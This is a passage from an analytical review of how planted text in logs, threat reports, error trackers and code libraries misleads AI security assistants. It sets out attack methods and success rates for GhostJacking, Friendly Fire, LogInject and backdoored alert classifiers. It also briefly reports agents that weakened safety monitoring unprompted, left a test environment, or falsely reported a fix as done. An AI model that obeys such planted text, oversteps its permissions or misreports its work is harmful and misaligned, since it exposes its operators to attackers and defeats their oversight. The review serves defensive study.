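Claims about attackers should count only the errors that planted text adds to those the assistant already makes. In Canale's cover-story test, Gemini 4 wrongly closed four of the 28 cases without a cover story, and the first round of cover stories raised the total to eight. The cover stories roughly doubled the error rate, but a team that removed them all would still have half of the errors.

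Breitinger and colleagues also found that larger models fell for planted notes less often, although they describe their experiments as demonstrations rather than measurements. They cite a test in which planted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. A test with fixed wording is weak, though, because an attacker can adapt the wording to the model, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did with code reviewers.

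### Why the success rates differ so much

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues report much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (July 2026). They introduced a testing framework called LogInject and a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (a fifth) contained hostile text. They call the attack passive because the text sits in storage until an analyst asks the assistant about the logs.

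They tested attacks on three production models with four objectives: hiding the attacker's activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 88.2%. The average success rate across Pandey and Bhujang's twelve undefended conditions was 26.6%.

Part of the gap comes from what each average includes. Half of Pandey and Bhujang's conditions used blunt orders or fake encoding, which almost always failed. The other half, which used false authority or forged structure, averaged about 50%. The LogInject average combines different harms. Hiding activity and creating false alarms both give false information about attacks, but extracting information is theft, and taking over an output may be easier than getting a model to overlook a clear sign of a break-in.

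The choice of model alone could explain the rest of the gap between the two log studies. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted the same texts in cloud logs for eight models that debug software and can run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it 86.2% of the time. Shah counted commands rather than false statements, but the range across models is wider than the whole gap between the two log studies.

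The amount of other material the model is given also affects whether an attack works. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised suspicious events from a store of logs. The attacker tried to make the summary tell analysts to contact an email address the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, and in 60.4% when there were only ten log entries, one of them poisoned. With 50 entries, the models received the poisoned one every time but never followed its instructions.

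In some other conditions, the search step never passed the poisoned entry to the model. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the model resisted the text or that it never saw it. Distinguishing the two requires a test that records both whether the model received the entry and whether it followed it. The models also differed widely here. With ten entries, Qwen 2.5 7B followed a single poisoned entry in every run, while Phi-3 Mini's average attack success rate over all nine conditions was 2.4%.

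In Pandey and Bhujang's test, GPT-4o-mini processed each log separately, so no other entries appeared alongside the planted text. Their 96% figure might well be lower for a summary of a thousand entries. But a large volume of logs is not dependable protection, because analysts usually narrow a search to the few entries that look suspicious, and those are likely to include the attacker's.

The studies differ in all of these respects, so they cannot show how much each difference matters, and none of their averages can be taken as the general success rate of such attacks. To learn its own risk, an organisation has to test its own model with its own logs and its usual number of entries per question.

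### Hiding a whole attack

A break-in usually leaves several log entries, so the suppression rate for one entry does not give the chance of hiding the whole attack. Suppose that an intrusion has five logged steps, each with a false claim of authority, and that the assistant labels each step benign with probability 0.68. If the five outcomes are independent, the probability that it labels all of them benign is

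0.68⁵ ≈ 0.145

If the five outcomes were independent, the assistant would flag at least one step in about 85% of attacks. Independence is doubtful, though, because the same model reads much the same claim five times, and whatever led it to accept the claim once will probably lead it to accept the claim again. In the extreme case, the model accepts either all five claims or none, and the probability of hiding the whole attack rises from about 0.15 to 0.68. The true probability is probably between these two figures.

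The assistant misses an average of 3.4 of the five steps in both cases. If the outcomes are independent, the misses are spread over many attacks, and the assistant still detects at least one step in most of them. If the outcomes coincide, the same number of misses is concentrated in fewer attacks, which go completely undetected.

Whether failures are independent matters more as models improve. If the probability of failure at each step fell to 0.2, one five-step attack in 3,125 would stay hidden if the failures were independent, but one in five would if they coincided. A test that measures only the failure rate for single entries cannot distinguish between these cases. If the assistant writes one summary of all five steps, the calculation does not apply, because the attacker has only one output to corrupt.

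Canale counted whole attacks as well as alerts. In three simulations of a complete detection system with Gemini 4 as its last stage, the model closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack. Every one of those attacks still had another alert open, because the system spreads the evidence of an attack over the accounts and machines involved. But in three further simulations, Gemini 4 closed the last alert for four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on its verdict. An attack with an open alert may also go undiscovered, because an analyst may close the alert if it concerns a minor step, such as a single odd login.

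### The wrong machine

SpiderLabs, a team at the security company LevelBlue, tested in 2025 whether planted text could shift the blame for an attack. The tester made a failed login attempt on a Windows computer, which an attacker can do without a password, and put the text in the user name and domain fields. Windows recorded both fields. The text contained instructions to give a different workstation and source address in any summary and not to mention the change.

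The tester then gave the event to a language model set up as a SOC helper. The model named the payroll workstation and the address the tester had chosen. The time, login type and error codes in its summary were correct, but it did not mention the planted text. It recommended that the analyst check the false address for signs of compromise. In the tester's scenario, the team investigates payroll while the attack continues elsewhere.

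LevelBlue published only one run, using an unnamed model and a short prompt written for the test. The result shows that planted text can make a model alter details, but not how often this would happen. GPT-4o-mini had ignored blunt orders when it labelled logs. LevelBlue's planted text was also an order, but it was to alter two details, not to abandon the task, which may make it harder to recognise as hostile.

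LevelBlue also told Microsoft how much text the two Windows fields accept. Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That decision is defensible, since Windows had accurately recorded what it received and the mistake arose in the summary. An analyst who opened the original event would see the true address next to the planted text.

In their main demonstration, Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk, with a note saying that the animals were triceratopses. They then asked Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, whether the disk held any pictures classified as rhinos. The model answered that there were none and cited the note as its reason. It could not check the photographs because the software that connected it to the disk passed on only text. When the researchers gave it a way to view the photographs, it pointed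 out that the note contradicted them.

Better access to evidence can greatly improve an assistant that relies on an attacker's description because it cannot inspect the thing described. Such access would not have helped the model in the SpiderLabs test, which needed to give the recorded address more weight than a request in the user name.

There is less evidence on invented attacks. Karanjai and colleagues include false alarms among their objectives, but anyone can already cause those without a language model, by sending a company suspicious-looking traffic. Planted text also lets an attacker choose the details of the false alarm. For example, an outsider who cannot reach the payroll computer can still make it look like the source of an attack.

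### Harmful links and advice

A flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's widely available assistant for managing cloud systems, could lead it to pass on an attacker's link. The security company Tenable reported the flaw to Google in December 2024. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an attacker could plant text in a web request to a company's public service, in the field that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The service would log the request, and when an employee later asked the assistant about the logs, the assistant would process the planted text as well.

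In Tenable's demonstration, the assistant displayed a link to a phishing page, a fake page that collects passwords. A routine question from an employee about the latest activity could be enough to make the assistant read the attacker's request. The employee saw the planted text only if they opened the additional details of the answer. The link therefore seemed to come from Google's assistant inside Google's console, which made it more convincing than most phishing emails.

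SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* lists seven Google Cloud services through which an attacker could have planted such text without logging in. Tenable's researchers thought an attacker could also have told Gemini to look up badly configured permissions and put the results into a link, though they said only that this "should be possible". Such an attack would have stolen information, not just produced a false answer.

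Google said that it had fixed the flaw by 5 March 2025, eleven weeks after the report. Its log summaries no longer turn web addresses into clickable links. This display change removes the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but by itself it would not stop the model from following planted text and giving a false account of the logs.

An assistant's advice can be harmful even if it contains no link. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, Mistral 7B produced a summary that described a suspicious event in the usual style, followed by an instruction to report it to the attacker's email address, as if company procedure required this. An analyst who complied would inform the attacker about the investigation. The warning would make the advice more believable, because an assistant that has just reported an attack does not seem to be working for the attacker.

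### Falsehoods planted in advance

Threat intelligence is an obvious target for poisoning because much of it comes from open sources. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on real threat reports and had it write false ones. They then used the fakes to poison a system that extracts facts from such reports, as *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes. Anyone can now use far stronger models, so writing a convincing false report is no longer an obstacle.

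*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) explains how false reports reach an assistant. When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves a fixed number of documents, *k*, that most resemble the question, and the model answers from those. The attack succeeds once at least *M* of the *k* documents are false. Fake reports about a well-known threat have to outnumber or outrank many genuine ones, but a few fakes can be enough for a new threat because there may be hardly any genuine reports. An assistant is therefore easiest to mislead about new threats, which analysts also know least about.

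Jia and colleagues tested their system, which scores the credibility of sources, on five questions about four well-known hacker groups, with planted documents that gave false answers. One document attributed Cozy Bear, a Russian group, to China. Another described Scattered Spider, a criminal group, as a team that companies hire to test their defences. The system answered four questions correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only false documents and gave no answer. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the last one shows that ranking sources is of limited use when the search finds no genuine ones. Human readers may also miss false documents. Jia and colleagues cite a study in which people, whatever their background, could not distinguish generated threat intelligence from genuine threat intelligence.

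Someone can also train a falsehood into the model itself. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagined a security team downloading a model that somebody else had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job). They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on about a thousand artificial alerts, plus 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that they deliberately labelled benign. Both models then classified all of Alice's malicious alerts as benign and scored 82.7% on the ordinary test. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a model can perform well in general while ignoring one person's attacks.

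Their figures also fit a less alarming explanation, that the poisoned models labelled every alert benign. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that did this would have scored about as well. Before any training, Qwen scored 17.3% and labelled none of Alice's alerts benign, as a model that labelled everything malicious would. That score and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as one would expect if the poisoned models had switched to labelling everything benign. Such a model would be useless, but a team could discover that by testing it on a few known attacks by other users, whereas a backdoor that affected only Alice would pass that test. To demonstrate such a backdoor, the researchers would have to report how often the poisoned models still recognised other users' attacks.

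## Weakened and disrupted defences

An attacker can use a compromised assistant against defences as well as the people who read its answers. The assistant may stop analysing the attacker's activity, weaken a protective setting, or turn a working defence on legitimate users, for example by blocking customers. The evidence for these three mechanisms is uneven. Malware authors have tried to stop AI analysis, but the best-documented attempt was reported without a test of whether it works. In laboratory tests, researchers have repeatedly led agents to propose or make harmful changes. Outsiders could turn automatic blockers on innocent users years before anyone used a language model for blocking.

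### Stopping the analysis

Security teams increasingly give suspicious programs to a language model for a first look, and some malware now contains text intended for the model. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a program that copies saved passwords and browser data from Macs and lets its operator run commands on those computers. SentinelLABS found the program through an update to Apple's built-in malware scanner in early June, and links it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

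Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages about expired logins, exhausted memory or disk space, repeated operation failures and injection vulnerabilities. The block of messages imitates the formatting that analysis software uses to separate a sample from the software's own instructions, so a model might mistake the messages for real ones about its own session. SentinelLABS concludes that they are meant to make an AI tool abandon, cut short or refuse the analysis.

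The file is good evidence of what an attacker wanted, but whether the fake messages would work, and how often, is unknown. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no test in which an AI tool failed. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus products, did not detect the file, but this is not evidence that the fake messages work, because those scanners look for known patterns and do not follow instructions in text.

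Earlier attempts were simpler. SentinelLABS cites a Windows prototype, described in 2025 by Check Point, another security company, that contained a single instruction meant to evade AI-based detection. Hades and Shai-Hulud, two newer pieces of malicious code, each carried one block of text to confuse or stop an AI tool. Gaslight has 38 messages, but without a test nobody can say that they work better than a single message.

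The damage from a stopped analysis depends on what the surrounding software does next. If it holds every unfinished file for a person to review, the attacker has used up analysts' time. At Elastic's estimate of 30 minutes per manual investigation, a hundred such files would take 50 hours. If the software releases any file the assistant didn't flag, the malware gets through. An analysis that ends early may be worse than one that never starts, because it can still produce a report, and readers may not notice that the report covers only the harmless first part of the program.

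A model's caution can even help the attacker. Developers train models to be wary of planted instructions, and a tool that stops work whenever it detects a possible one would do what Gaslight seems designed to make it do. Gaslight's false warnings about injection vulnerabilities may be there for that reason. A tool can avoid this by treating suspected planted text as a finding. Legitimate programs have little reason to contain fake messages from somebody else's analysis software, so a file that contains them should be treated as more suspicious and sent to a person sooner.

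### A repair that lets the attacker in

An agent that repairs computer systems gives an attacker more to work with. Pasquini and colleagues showed how an outsider could get such an agent to choose a repair that makes a system less secure. Their attack has five stages:

1. The attacker uses a company's public website to learn what software it runs, and picks a "repair" that would weaken it. One choice is a return to an old version with a publicly known security hole.
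2. The attacker sends requests that fail. Applications record failures in detail so that engineers can trace them, and the record often includes whatever the user sent. In this way a false explanation of the failures, with the harmful repair attached, gets into the telemetry.
3. The same failures may raise an alert that starts the agent. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker only has to wait.
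4. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause, finds the planted explanation and proposes the planted repair. Depending on the set-up, an engineer or another agent carries it out.
5. The attacker breaks in through the hole that the repair has opened.

Pasquini and colleagues call the technique adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the job its makers intended. In the adversarial version, an attacker plants the shortcut, which consists of a plausible but wrong explanation and an easy but harmful remedy. The agent picks the remedy because it looks like the quickest way to complete its task. The agent never has to abandon its owner's goal, which is the main difference from an injected order to do something else.

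The name does not quite fit, because the experiments did not reward the agents for answering quickly. "Planted misdiagnosis" would describe what happened at least as well, but the existing name draws attention to the agents' tendency to rush to finish, which the attack exploits.

The tests used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates company systems and their faults. The researchers attacked three applications: a social network, an online shop for astronomy equipment and a hotel booking service. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and tried to make the agents propose one of three harmful repairs. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 attacks. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, which happened 90% of the time on average.

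| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, astronomy shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Harmful repair | Older, vulnerable version 93%; untrusted source of software 88%; weaker configuration 88% |

The difference between the two models is too large to put down to chance. GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that the log entries were oddly formed and contained repair advice that didn't belong there. Pasquini and colleagues also single out the return to an older version as the most effective repair, because it most resembles ordinary maintenance. They may be right, but with 60 attacks for each kind of repair, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance.

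The hotel service was harder to attack because the only outside text in its telemetry was the web addresses that visitors had requested. The standard encoding of those addresses garbled the planted explanation, so the agent ignored it in some runs. A company could lose this accidental protection just by changing how it records requests.

The attack needed few contaminated telemetry entries to succeed. For every hundred requests, it left about 75 in the social network's telemetry but only five or six in the shop's, and it still succeeded against the shop 92% of the time. This seems to conflict with the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, in which one poisoned entry among 50 had no effect. The results probably differ because the models in those tests summarised whatever entries they received, while a repair agent looks for errors, and the errors contained the attacker's text.

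The agents were also not very good at their ordinary work. Without any attack, Flash with GPT-4.1 completed half of its 36 runs on standard tasks such as finding and repairing a faulty setting. When attacked, it proposed the attacker's repair 82% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that the attack works so well because diagnosing a fault is difficult and the attacker supplies a finished answer.

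The applications had no real fault in the main tests, so there was no true explanation to compete with the attacker's. This favours the attacker but is not unrealistic, because an attacker who can trigger the alert can also choose a time when nothing else is wrong. The attack was somewhat less successful when no alert started the agent, working in 11 of 15 runs with Flash and GPT-4.1.

Blunter methods never led an agent to propose a harmful repair. The researchers attached the same kind of repair to ten well-known styles of injected instruction and tried each three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised a malicious visitor and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the instruction but still recommended repairs for the errors the attacker had caused, wasting effort on a fault that did not exist.

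#### What the 90% leaves out

These tests counted a success whenever the agent proposed a harmful repair, without requiring a person to approve it. Pasquini and colleagues designed the repairs to look reasonable to an engineer but did not test them on engineers, so the success rate could be much lower in a system that requires human approval.

Reviewers may find a false diagnosis hard to catch because the agents often added correct details to it. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned, and cited it as the reason for the repair. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct. The mistake was blaming the fault on that version, and the engineer would have to repeat the diagnosis to discover it.

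The 90% rate also applies to an unsuspecting defender. When the same team repeated the tests with its own filter, AIOpsShield, the filter stopped every attack. OpenAI released both models before May 2025, and the better one resisted more often. The 90% therefore shows what an outsider could achieve against an ordinary system in 2025, and is a poor estimate for a well-defended system at the end of 2026.

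Pasquini and colleagues expect the technique to transfer readily to AI systems in security operations centres, which read similar logs with similar tools, but they did not test this. Security agents might be more likely to detect an attack, since they are set up to look for hostile material, but they also have permission to change more sensitive settings.

### A blocked request that still does harm

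In August 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet demonstrated a related technique, which it calls GhostJacking, against newer software at the security conference DEF CON. The main demonstration begins with a firewall that works correctly.

Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, offers companies a firewall that blocks malicious requests before they reach a website and records them word for word. In Tenet's scenario, the attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block, containing text that looks like a finding from a security scanner. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to go through the blocked requests, the agent reads the false finding and tries to fix the reported problem by changing the company's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find its website and deliver its email. The change redirects the company's visitors and email to the attacker.

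According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reports the issue as resolved, so the analyst has false information as well as a damaged defence. The firewall is still running, but it no longer protects the redirected traffic. Once the attacker starts reading the redirected email, the incident is also an attack carried out with the agent's access.

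In this scenario, blocking a request puts its text in front of the agent. This creates a weakness because analysts generally treat a blocked request as resolved, which is reasonable given that the request failed.

The attack works only if the agent can both read the firewall's records and change DNS settings. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which Cursor, a coding agent, had both permissions. An agent that could only read the records might still have recommended the change, but it could not have redirected anything. The researchers advise companies to have a person approve every command, but this protection depends on how carefully that person checks.

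#### Nine times out of ten

Tenet says the attack on Cloudflare's set-up worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media reports that the model was Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and even 55% would be a serious problem for a company whose domain is at stake.

The result is surprising because Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command in Shah's earlier LogJack experiments. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, which used false alerts in the monitoring service Datadog, Claude Code ran an attacker's command with the same model. The difference must therefore lie in the planted text, the surrounding software or the permissions. A model's good score in one test evidently does not carry over to every product built on that model.

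Tenet also had an AI agent develop an attack against another AI agent. Each refusal gave the attacking agent a clue to what the target would accept, until the attack succeeded. Tenet described this part as a "controlled lab test", with two separate sessions and no shared memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues used the same kind of rehearsal against code reviewers.

Nobody appears to have confirmed a real victim. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported attacks were laboratory tests, with no verified damage to customers. It warns against applying the success rate to other models or deployments. PointGuard sells controls for AI agents, so it has little reason to understate the danger.

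The number of companies at risk is much less certain than some of the coverage implies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) says that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on how many of them use the products, with 42% using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable only if it has also connected an agent that can both read the firewall's records and change its settings. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Those six are about 1% of the list, though there may be others that Tenet did not find.

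Tenet has a commercial interest in these results because it sells companies protection from rogue agents. It had launched publicly only two months before the talk. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Tenet's claims that thousands of organisations were open to attacks of this general kind, and that its platform had stopped more than ten attempts at a single customer. At DEF CON, Tenet's researchers said that the "real fix" was to watch what an agent is about to do and stop it in time, which is close to what the company sells. This does not make the demonstrations false, and Tenet also released a free protective tool and reported the problems to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. But no independent team has yet measured the success rate, which is the figure most worth checking.

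Tenet's supporters have a good argument that it is hard to notice when a compromised agent changes where a company's domain points, because the agent uses permissions that its owner gave it. But most companies rarely make this change, so they can raise an alert every time it happens, whoever makes it, as long as the alert goes to a person rather than to the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's report that defenders cannot flag the attack at all is therefore too strong.

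#### One AI vouches for another

A third demonstration involved Sentry, a service that collects software error reports, and its AI agent, Seer. Tenet planted a false error report containing a harmful fix. When a coding agent asked Sentry about the error, Seer read the report and passed on the fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent trusted Seer and ran the harmful code.

The harm in this case is an attack, but the way the false information reached the coding agent also matters for defences. The coding agent might have been suspicious of advice in a stranger's error report. Instead, it received the advice as a finding from Seer, which it trusted, without the information about its source that would have warned it to be careful.

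A second agent can usefully check the first only if it can see the original evidence or gather its own. If it receives only the first agent's summary, its agreement adds almost no assurance that the first agent is right. Elastic forbids its log-reading agents from judging what they find, which should at least keep them from passing on an attacker's conclusion as their own.

### When no attacker is involved

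Agents can also weaken a defence without being told to. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

An AI agent may switch off a monitor because an attacker planted text in something it read, or because doing so helped it finish its task. Only the first case is a compromise, but both leave the same change in the records. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent read before it acted. Many companies record their software's actions, but a record of everything a model read is much larger.

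For the person responsible for a monitor, why an AI agent switched it off may matter less than whether the agent had permission to. An agent without that permission can't switch off the monitor, whether it has been compromised or makes a mistake. An intruder can also exploit a monitor that went down by accident.

### Defences turned on legitimate users

A defence can do harm by blocking too much. Kaheh and colleagues give the example of asking Cyber Sentinel to block every IP address reported today. Suppose the threat feeds list 400 addresses, of which 399 belong to attackers and one is the address through which the company's own remote staff connect, put on a feed by someone who wants to disrupt the company. Blocking all 400 would cut off those staff.

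An analyst types the request, and Cyber Sentinel finds the 400 addresses and has Wazuh block them all. Remote staff soon can't reach any of the monitored machines.

Although 99.75% of the blocks are correct, that figure is misleading because their effects differ so much. Blocking most of the 399 hostile addresses makes little difference on any given day, since few of them were about to attack this company, but blocking the remaining address stops people from working. An accidental error in a feed would usually affect an address that nobody at the company uses, while an attacker can choose the address the company most needs.

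Suppose the analyst then hears that colleagues are locked out and asks Cyber Sentinel about the address. The system searches the same database and correctly answers that a feed reported the address today. This seems to justify the block, but it only repeats the claim that caused it. An analyst working remotely may also have difficulty lifting the block, because they are now locked out too.

The mistake required no planted instruction, so resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. A short conventional program could make the same mistake, but the language model makes a sweeping action easy. An analyst who had to write a query and read its results before blocking anything would have had a small chance of noticing a familiar address in a list of 400.

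Cyber Sentinel's blacklist is less disruptive because a match only raises an alert. The same false entry would send the SOC a burst of alerts about its own remote staff. These would be irritating and might hide something more serious, but everyone could keep working while an analyst fixed the problem.

#### The blockers of 2007

Attackers could turn automatic defences against their owners long before language models. *Log injection*, a June 2007 article by the developer Daniel Cid (writing as dcid), examined three free programs that protected servers from password guessing. DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban all read the server's login records and blocked any address with too many failed logins. DenyHosts had more than 6,000 users, according to its website.

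The login records contained text that visitors had supplied, such as user names. Cid found that an outsider could word this text to look like the server's own report of a failed login from another address. The programs searched for such reports with patterns so loose that they also matched the fake ones, and they then blocked the other address even though no failed login had come from it.

DenyHosts had a worse flaw, which let an outsider replace a single address with a term that stood for every address in the world. By default, the program added this term to its block list after five failed logins, and nobody could then log in to the server from outside. Cid noted that listing addresses the program should never block did not help. *DenyHosts* (2007), a security advisory from Gentoo, which makes a version of Linux, confirmed that an attacker could shut out legitimate users this way without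 an account.

Cid also wrote OSSEC, a competitor to the three programs, and he mentioned that it did not have the flaw. But anyone could repeat his tests, and the developers of BlockHosts and Fail2ban soon fixed their programs. Cid himself published a fix for DenyHosts that made the pattern match only at the end of a line.

In a 2025 test, LevelBlue's SpiderLabs also put text into the user name of a failed login, and a language model then attributed the attempt to the wrong computer. As in 2007, the original record was accurate but the program misread it. If the model had been able to block addresses, it could have cut off the payroll workstation, just as the 2007 programs blocked innocent addresses.

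A programmer can repair a pattern-matching defence by tightening the pattern and checking that the known attack no longer works. A language model has no such pattern to tighten. It may be harder to fool with a crude imitation, because it can detect that a user name contains something that is clearly not a name. But if planted text does fool it, a change that stops one wording may leave others working.

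Ordinary software around the model can still apply exact rules. A company could keep a list of addresses that no assistant may block, and have a conventional program check every request against it. In the example with the 400 addresses, this would have kept the remote staff from being blocked, provided their connection was on the list. The check would also have to cover ranges of addresses. DenyHosts shows how such a list can fail on a kind of entry that its author did not expect.

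Some specialists thought that better patterns would not solve the problem. The day after Cid's announcement, Ormandy (2007), a security researcher, replied on the Full Disclosure mailing list that he had discussed several such attacks the year before and told the programs' developers that there would be more. He considered the approach "fundamentally flawed" because it let strangers write the text on which a powerful program acted. He pointed out that even users with no special rights on a server could usually create log entries, and could make them match any pattern.

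Ormandy preferred not to block password guessers at all. If a server accepts only strong passwords, their attempts don't matter, and nobody needs a program that might block the wrong person. For anyone who insisted on automatic blocking, Ormandy recommended at least taking the addresses from the operating system's structured record of failed logins rather than from free text.

His first suggestion does not cover every kind of attack, since a company can't always ignore an address that is already sending out stolen data. But it does apply to much of what a request like "block everything reported today" would block. Most of those 400 addresses could not harm a well-maintained system, so the company would have risked locking out its own staff for very little extra protection.

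## Attacks carried out through the assistant

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to test its own web servers for weaknesses. Someone who controls one of those servers could hijack the agent by planting text on the server that gets it to attack the bank. A bank employee could tell the agent to test a competitor's servers and falsely claim that the competitor had agreed, which would be misuse by the agent's operator. Or the agent could break into another company's systems without being asked, because a break-in looked like a way to complete its task.

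Researchers have hijacked agents many times, but mostly in tests that ended at the first harmful step. The longest break-ins at real companies came from dishonest operators and, in July 2026, from agents that had left a test environment.

### A penetration tester turned against its user

Penetration-testing agents are especially exposed to hijacking because they connect to untrusted systems and run commands to exploit whatever they find. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested what a hostile server can do to such an agent. They used CAI, an open-source framework from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. Rynning had discovered and reported the weakness they tested.

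In the researchers' worked example, the agent first checks a web server and receives an ordinary response. It then fetches a page containing a false vulnerability report and a disguised command that, if run, would give the attacker control of the tester's computer. Less than 20 seconds after first contacting the server, the agent has decoded the command and is preparing to run it. The researchers intercept the command before the attack reaches its last step.

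The agent had worked out that the command would open a connection, but it treated this as part of the vulnerability it was supposed to exploit. Such commands are routine in penetration testing, so a model that would refuse one in other contexts may accept it during a test. CAI had also labelled the server's response as data. Based on the agent's behaviour, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label made the planted text look more trustworthy, but they did not measure this effect.

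The paper reports a 100% success rate against unprotected agents, which means that each of its 14 variants of the attack worked at least once. The researchers tried every variant ten times, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%). The rate ranged from 70% to 100% depending on the kind of disguise. The average time was 20.1 seconds, so "under 20 seconds" describes the worked example better than the typical attack. "Unprotected" is also a little misleading, because CAI's earlier guardrails were apparently switched on. The agents lacked only the four-layer defence that the paper proposes.

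In one variant, the agent sent its settings, including an access key, to the attacker's server. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out that an attacker could set up a server as bait and collect keys from every tester whose agent visits it. An intruder who controls one client's server might also use this attack to reach the testing firm, whose computers may hold passwords and unpublished findings for many other clients.

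All 140 attempts were on CAI, so they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that current security agents in general are unsafe in hostile environments without extensive defences. A company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product, though, and more reason to overstate how well its fix works.

### A code reviewer that runs the attacker's program

An assistant that reviews code, unlike one that does penetration testing, can do much of its work without running anything. But in July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could get a code reviewer to run a harmful program, using an attack the institute calls Friendly Fire.

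The researchers tested the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with no add-ons or custom settings. Claude Code ran in "auto-mode" with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex ran in "auto-review" with GPT-5.5. In these modes, the agent runs a command without asking the user if a classifier rates it as safe enough. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend the modes as safer than letting the agent run every command unchecked, and they are more convenient than approving each command by hand.

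The researchers copied geopy, a library that programmers use to look up map coordinates. They added a harmful program disguised as a security checker and documentation that recommended using it. Then they asked each agent to test the library's security. The agent read the documentation, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. This was remote code execution, because the attacker's program ran on the reviewer's machine.

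Nothing in the library used the harmful program, so a company that installed the library without reviewing it would not have run the program. Many companies install new versions of libraries automatically. Because attackers have recently tampered with popular libraries, some companies may have an agent check each new version, and with Friendly Fire that check would start the attack.

The institute designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models, including OpenAI's, so an attacker would not need to know which of the two products a victim uses. In some runs, Sonnet 5 ran the program even after detecting that the added files did not belong to the real library, and Opus 4.8 ran it even after detecting that it did not match its supposed source code.

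The institute published no run counts. It reports only that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", which could mean a success rate of 20% or 95%. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can work on four models, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own reviewer would fail.

In a cruder attack in May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction for AI agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. Claude Code detected the instruction and did not carry it out, but some other agents did. This fits the log analysis results, in which blunt orders usually failed and plausible claims often succeeded. A recommendation to run a security checker is harder to recognise as hostile, because many legitimate projects include one. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library with this recommendation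 contained any prompt injection, neither model found it.

The institute told both companies about the attack and offered to help them reproduce it, although the attack fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. The institute does not mention a reply from either. The tests predate newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better or worse. The researchers stopped once their program was running and did not try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They mention earlier flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, but those do not show that this attack would have escaped. The institute concludes that governments should not rush such agents into critical infrastructure.

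### False error reports at real companies

In June, Muncaster (2026) reported figures from outside the laboratory in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The figures came from Tenet, the startup behind the later GhostJacking demonstrations. Agentjacking uses false error reports in Sentry, as the later demonstration with Seer did. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's reporting key, and websites publish that key because visitors' browsers need it to report errors.

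An attacker sends a false report that contains a harmful command presented as Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent reads the report and runs the command with all the developer's permissions. Tenet found that agents ran such commands even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

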